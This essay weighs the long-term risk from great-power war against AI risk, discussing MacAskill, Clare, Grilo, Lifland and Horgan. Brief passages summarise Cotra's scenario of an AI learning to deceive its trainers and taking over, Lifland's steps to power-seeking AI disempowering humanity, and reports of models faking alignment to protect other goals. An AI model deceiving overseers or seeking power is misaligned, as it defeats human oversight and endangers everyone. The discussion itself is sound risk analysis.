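In his later 80,000 Hours profile, Clare estimates a 0.05 to 2 percent chance that war seriously damages the long-term future this century. For the lower end, he assigns a 0.005 percent extinction risk to each of five sources: nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war. Together these add up to 0.025 percent. For the upper end, he starts from Braumoeller's power law, which implies that any war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. Fifty wars in a century would then carry a total risk of about 1.5 percent. Clare thinks this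 is too high and settles on 1 percent. He then doubles both figures to allow for lasting damage short of extinction.

Braumoeller's figure may be too low because it includes only soldiers' deaths. If one civilian died for every soldier, four billion battle deaths would be enough for human extinction. But the figure also depends on a pattern found in much smaller wars holding for a war more than a hundred times as deadly as the Second World War. Nearly every leader would want to stop long before that point, and an army would struggle to keep fighting as its society disappeared.

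People also differ in what they count as a risk from war. In the discussion of *How bad could a war get*, a contributor explained that they had considered only the risk excluding AI, biological and nuclear weapons. Clare's figures include those weapons, so the two can't be compared directly.

MacAskill's own estimates imply a danger of roughly the size Clare suggests. Suppose his remark about hot and cold wars leaves out AI takeover, so that over half of his 0.1 to 1 percent risk involves war. The war-related risk is then between 0.05 and 1 percent. If the chance of a great-power war is one in three, and all of the war-related risk comes from such a war, dividing by one third gives a 0.15 to 3 percent chance that the war would end civilisation. That is 5 to 100 times Braumoeller's figure for an average war, which seems reasonable for a war between nuclear powers.

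If cold wars are included and the chance of a hot or cold war is 60 percent, the same risk is spread over more scenarios, and the chance of disaster in each falls to between about 0.08 and 1.7 percent. Some of the risk would also come from cold wars that never turned hot, for example through an accident in a weapons laboratory, so less of it would come from fighting.

### Do past wars show that extinction is very unlikely?

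In 2022 Clare estimated about a 1 percent chance of an extinction-level war this century. Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks, responded that estimates like this are far too high. He took the share of the world's population that died as soldiers in each year from 1816 to 2014 and kept the worst tenth of the years. He fitted 111 types of statistical distribution to them and used each one to estimate the chance that war would kill everybody in a single year, assuming one civilian death for every soldier killed. The median estimate from the 100 best-fitting distributions was 6.36 × 10^-14 a year, or about one in 16 trillion.

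The disagreement is mostly about how to extrapolate. When Grilo fitted a power law to the same years, he got a risk of 0.0122 percent a year, almost exactly what Clare's estimate implies. Grilo objects that a power law has no upper limit. It would make a war with 80 billion deaths about a third as likely as one with eight billion, although there are not 80 billion people. The probabilities must therefore fall faster than a power law predicts at some point, but the data can't show where because, on his assumptions, even the worst year killed only about 0.3 percent of humanity.

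Grilo's answer also depends heavily on using the median. The mean of the same hundred fits is about twenty billion times higher, at 0.132 percent a year, which would imply a 12 percent chance of extinction by war in a century. Grilo rejects the mean because a few extreme results dominate it. Clare and another commenter replied that when nobody knows which distribution is right, the possibility of a very dangerous one should count for a lot. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war and gave Grilo feedback, said that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science".

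Grilo pointed out that a power law as dangerous as Clare's implied about a 15 percent chance of extinction in any war that killed a tenth of humanity in a year. Clare agreed that this seemed high and that his earlier estimates had been too large, perhaps by a factor of about ten, but he thought Grilo had overcorrected. He still thought that new weapons had changed how large wars could become, as machine guns and bombers had done before 1945.

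Another commenter argued that one could apply the same method to deaths from cars and factory machines and conclude that AI could never cause extinction. The commenter said that people who worry about extinction from war are imagining a different kind of war from those in the data. Grilo answered that past wars are a much better guide to future wars than car accidents are to AI. He added that war deaths as a share of world population show no clear trend over six centuries, and that the area nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89 percent since 1962. But he presents his tiny figure as a starting point, and accepts that evidence about weapons could justify a much higher one.

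The record of past wars is a good reason to doubt that a conventional war could kill everyone. It is much less informative about engineered pathogens, because none of those wars involved a pandemic designed to be as deadly as possible. An estimate of that danger has to start from what the pathogens could do and how likely states are to make them.

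## Does war or AI deserve more concern?

By MacAskill's estimates, AI is a bigger worry than war. He thinks that this century AI takeover has around a 3 percent chance of happening and is at least three times as likely as the end of civilisation from other causes. In the notes to What We Owe The Future, he says the lock-in of bad human values concerns him much more than takeover does. But war could make both takeover and bad lock-in more likely, so the case for preventing war depends partly on how dangerous AI is.

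### How war, AI and lock-in connect

When two states each fear that the other will get a powerful technology first, both have a reason to neglect safety, even if the fear is mistaken. In his profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare writes that early in the Cold War analysts thought the Soviet nuclear arsenal was larger than America's and that the gap was growing. They were wrong, but the belief helped to drive the arms race. Governments could easily make the same mistake about AI, since software is easier to hide than missiles.

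Advanced AI could also lead to war by upsetting the balance of power. A country whose AI could do most human jobs might grow much faster than its rivals. If its AI could also track or disable their nuclear weapons, those weapons would no longer deter it. A state that expects a rival to reach this point may prefer to strike first. This is the same commitment problem that arises in other power transitions, but the shift in power would be more sudden. Clare doesn't think this escalation is inevitable, because the great powers could reach agreements on AI that benefit them all.

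The winner of a war might then use AI to make its values permanent. MacAskill's book supports this link more fully than the other two. In chapter 4, he discusses Nazism and long-lasting totalitarianism to show how bad a lock-in of values could be, and he argues that AI could help a regime entrench itself. He told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that AI might concentrate power in a single company, a single country or the AI systems themselves.

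*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill later wrote with Fin Moorhouse, describes in more detail how AI could entrench a dictatorship. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can desert them. An automated army would not desert, and a regime could copy the values of its AI systems unchanged.

The Second World War shows how much can depend on who wins. Most of the world was autocratic before it, and afterwards the victors built international institutions around human rights and cooperation. Clare suggests that if an authoritarian alliance won the next such war, it could use digital surveillance to entrench its power worldwide. He also points out that war doesn't always change values for the worse, as 1945 shows, so he puts more weight on its other harms.

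A victor can lock in its values this way only if its AI obeys it. If nobody has learned how to control advanced AI by then, an AI takeover is the more likely result, and it matters much less which side wins.

MacAskill writes less in the book about the other two links. In note 2.22 he places most of the risk in scenarios with a hot or cold war, but he doesn't explain there how the war would produce it. The fuller accounts of AI races and first strikes come from Clare and from MacAskill's later work.

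### Lifland's case for worrying more about AI

Lifland thinks the book badly underestimates AI. He put the chance of AI takeover this century at 35 percent, almost twelve times MacAskill's figure, and said that not much of it depends on a great-power war. He used a framework by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step, by 2100 | Lifland's probability | Chance of getting this far |
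|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at tasks that bring power | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 85 percent | 68 percent |
| It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power than versions that merely look attractive to deploy | 75 percent | 51 percent |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 90 percent | 46 percent |
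| They permanently disempower humanity | 80 percent | 37 percent |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 35 percent |

None of these steps involves war. Lifland recommends a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which a company trains an AI on many tasks and rewards it when people approve of the results. The AI learns that deceiving people sometimes earns more reward than honesty, and it takes over once the company has deployed many copies. Lifland doubts that events would follow this scenario exactly, but the scenario shows how a takeover could happen in peacetime, which is why he objects to MacAskill's remark about hot and cold wars.

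Lifland's 35 percent is very rough. He first published 40 percent, then corrected it after a reader noticed that he had multiplied the six numbers wrongly. He said that more thought could move his estimate anywhere between 10 and 90 percent. But other people who had studied the question also gave figures well above MacAskill's. Carlsmith had raised his own estimate for 2070 from 5 percent to over 10 percent, and the Samotsvety forecasters, including Lifland, gave a combined estimate of 25 percent for 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first.

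Part of the disagreement is about when transformative AI will arrive. Lifland infers from note 2.22 that MacAskill gives it about a 33 percent chance this century, by adding 30 percent for faster-than-exponential growth to the 3 percent for takeover. This implies that MacAskill puts the chance of takeover, if such AI arrives, at about 9 percent, while Lifland's figures imply about 44 percent. MacAskill's 3 percent estimate for takeover would rise to about 7 percent if he adopted only Lifland's 80 percent for arrival, and to about 14 percent if he adopted only Lifland's view of how dangerous the technology is. The larger disagreement is therefore about whether people can control advanced AI, and a forecast of war does little to settle that.

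MacAskill and Lifland also disagree about how bad an AI takeover would be. MacAskill argues that it differs from extinction because AI agents would carry on a civilisation of their own, so the question is "which civilisation continues". Lifland is at least 95 percent confident that such a civilisation would be bad.

MacAskill thanked Lifland for the review but said he was too busy to engage with it fully, so the best reply has to be reconstructed. It would be that great-power rivalry can lead to an AI takeover without any fighting. Rivalry gives developers less time to make AI safe, makes governments more willing to deploy it anyway, and makes it harder for countries to act together after a warning. Suppose, purely for illustration, that without rivalry the third, fourth and fifth steps had probabilities of 60, 75 and 70 percent instead of 75, 90 and 80. Lifland's total would fall from 35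 to about 20 percent, so rivalry would account for roughly two-fifths of the risk, even though it appears in none of the steps.

This answer supports MacAskill's claims about cold wars much better than his claims about hot ones. It also leaves a 20 percent risk even without any rivalry, more than six times MacAskill's figure for takeover. Someone who accepted Lifland's other numbers should still worry more about AI than about war, and might try to make the AI race safer before trying to end the rivalry behind it.

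MacAskill may not have meant to rank war above AI. Around the time of publication, he wrote online that he, like most people working on existential risks, thought the large majority of the risk came from AI. He also said he hadn't intended the book to show which problem should come first. These comments clarify his view but support Lifland's complaint about the book, since few readers would guess that view from note 2.22.

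### Horgan's case for worrying more about war

The science writer John Horgan made nearly the opposite complaint in Scientific American, that MacAskill worries too much about AI and too little about war. He grants that the book discusses war between great powers, but he wants it to confront militarism, which he describes as the assumption that war is a permanent part of human life and that nations must therefore keep armies. Preparing for war costs over $2 trillion a year, money that could go towards fighting poverty or pandemics. Horgan considers militarism neglected and tractable, two criteria MacAskill recommends for choosing a problem.

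A longtermist has a good reason to concentrate on wars between great powers. Most wars are too small to end civilisation or decide whose values last, and many of the harms Horgan lists, such as refugees and wasted money, fall mainly on people alive now. MacAskill can agree that these harms are terrible without addressing them in his book. But small wars can draw in great powers, as the Korean War did in 1950, so preventing local wars may matter more to his argument than his focus suggests.

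Horgan's claim that the problem is neglected is weaker. 80,000 Hours considers war much less neglected than some of its other top problems. Clare estimates that about 13,000 people work on the most relevant issues in the American government, think tanks and universities, while an earlier estimate put the number working on existential risks from AI at about 400. The first figure is little more than a guess that 5 percent of the people in related jobs work on great-power war, and the second has probably grown. Still, the first is more than thirty times the second. Horgan could reply that most of these people are trying to manage a world of armed states, and hardly any are trying to end it. That would make his own project neglected, though this may be because so few people can see how to do it.

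Horgan thinks war would be a tractable problem if people overcame their fatalism. He points out that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky could agree to end the war in Ukraine "today", but their armies were still fighting in 2026. Two leaders can prefer peace to war and still disagree about the terms. Horgan also asks how hostile nations could disarm without tempting one of them to attack, but he doesn't offer an answer.

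Clare guesses that reducing the chance of great-power conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than doing the same for a specific danger such as a biotech catastrophe. Success would reduce about five dangers at once, from nuclear weapons to AI, but that makes up for only half of the extra difficulty. He advises most people to work on a specific danger unless they would be two or three times more effective working on war. He admits the calculation is very rough.

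Horgan's dismissal of AI is out of date. He wrote that there were "no signs that machines will become self-motivated any time soon, if ever", and he doubted that scientists would soon work out how brains produce thought. AI developers turned out not to need that knowledge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* records that in early 2023 the best models did little better than guessing on hard science questions, and that two years later they outscored people with doctorates in the subject. By then researchers had also seen language models pretend to have the goals their trainers wanted, apparently to protect other goals. Whether or not that counts as self-motivation, an AI that competently pursues the wrong goal is dangerous.

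One of Horgan's points has become more important as a result. He notes that the American military is a major funder of AI research and that American weapons innovation sets off arms races. If so, militarism could help make AI dangerous, so his worry about war is also a reason to worry about AI.

### What the book advises

In note 2.22 MacAskill lists actions that seem good on many different worldviews, including reducing the risk of a great-power war, developing clean technology, and building bunkers to help humanity get through a catastrophe. He recommends sometimes choosing such actions even when a simple calculation favours something else, because people are bad at these calculations. In the final part of the book he is more cautious, and puts great-power war among the problems where learning more and keeping options open should come first.

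These two pieces of advice are compatible, because almost everybody can agree that a war would be bad without knowing how to prevent it. Clare gives the example of nuclear arsenals. Some researchers think that larger arsenals make great-power wars less likely but small wars more likely. Larger arsenals would also make the worst possible war even worse, so it is hard to tell whether arguing for more warheads or fewer would reduce the danger. Clare therefore suggests building expertise that will be useful in a crisis, for example on relations between the United States and China, instead of campaigning for a fixed set of policies.

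Patience is less suitable for AI if AI is advancing quickly. In the same note, MacAskill says he is inclined to build up resources to use decades from now rather than work immediately on AI policy that would matter only if artificial general intelligence (AGI) came soon. AGI is AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. His advice made sense when he thought AGI was probably far off, but he no longer thinks so.

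### How MacAskill's views have changed

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in an interview about his more recent work, "I've really changed my view on AI timelines." He and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that there was a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that the research effort of AI systems could grow at least 25-fold a year. They argue that once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort would grow enormously, and the world could make a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

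Such speed would make crises harder to manage. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and nuclear close calls would have come more than once a year. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had needed to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

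They also describe two ways rapid progress could cause a war. A state that developed a truly effective missile defence could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, and a leading power that expected its rivals to develop one might attack before they succeeded. Rapid progress could also set off a sudden power transition between China and the United States. They think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals, even after a full-scale exchange, but would be much more likely if automated industry let states build far larger ones.

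This largely reverses the connection in note 2.22, where war was the setting for most of the risk. In the newer paper, AI is the reason to expect new wars, and the short discussion of AI takeover does not mention war. That is much closer to how Lifland thinks a takeover would happen.

AI might also make peace easier to keep. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could program their automated armies to obey a treaty, in a way each could verify. A rising power could then promise not to exploit its future strength, and its rival would have less reason to attack early. But such an agreement could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it.

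MacAskill's estimate of the total danger has also risen. In a later comment under the username wdmacaskill, he put existential risk at a little below 20 percent. The risks in note 2.22 add up to at most 4 percent, though they form a narrower category. Much of his recent work is about how countries should govern AI together. His articles listed on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page include four from January 2026 on international AGI projects, world government and a global convention on the intelligence explosion.

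### Would an AI race lead to war?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI, meaning a war that a state starts because it fears the balance of power will shift against it. They judged the probability of such a war to be low in absolute terms. They also thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

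The second finding adds to the concern about lock-in. The attacker would already have AGI, so it would probably win, and afterwards no other state could challenge it. Such a war might kill far fewer people than a third world war but do more to determine which values last.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed keeping the peace through "mutually assured AI malfunction", under which any state that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, compare the idea to nuclear deterrence. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and assurance instead. The threat of sabotage could discourage a reckless race, but a state that was sabotaged might treat the attack as the start of a war.

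Leaders' beliefs about AI may affect the risk of war. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises about how the American government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. According to the newsletter Import AI, research like this poses a dilemma, because telling leaders how powerful AI could become may make them more willing to attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse's recommendation to raise awareness of the intelligence explosion carries some of this risk, but leaders who had never heard of the danger would have to make the same decisions with no time to prepare.
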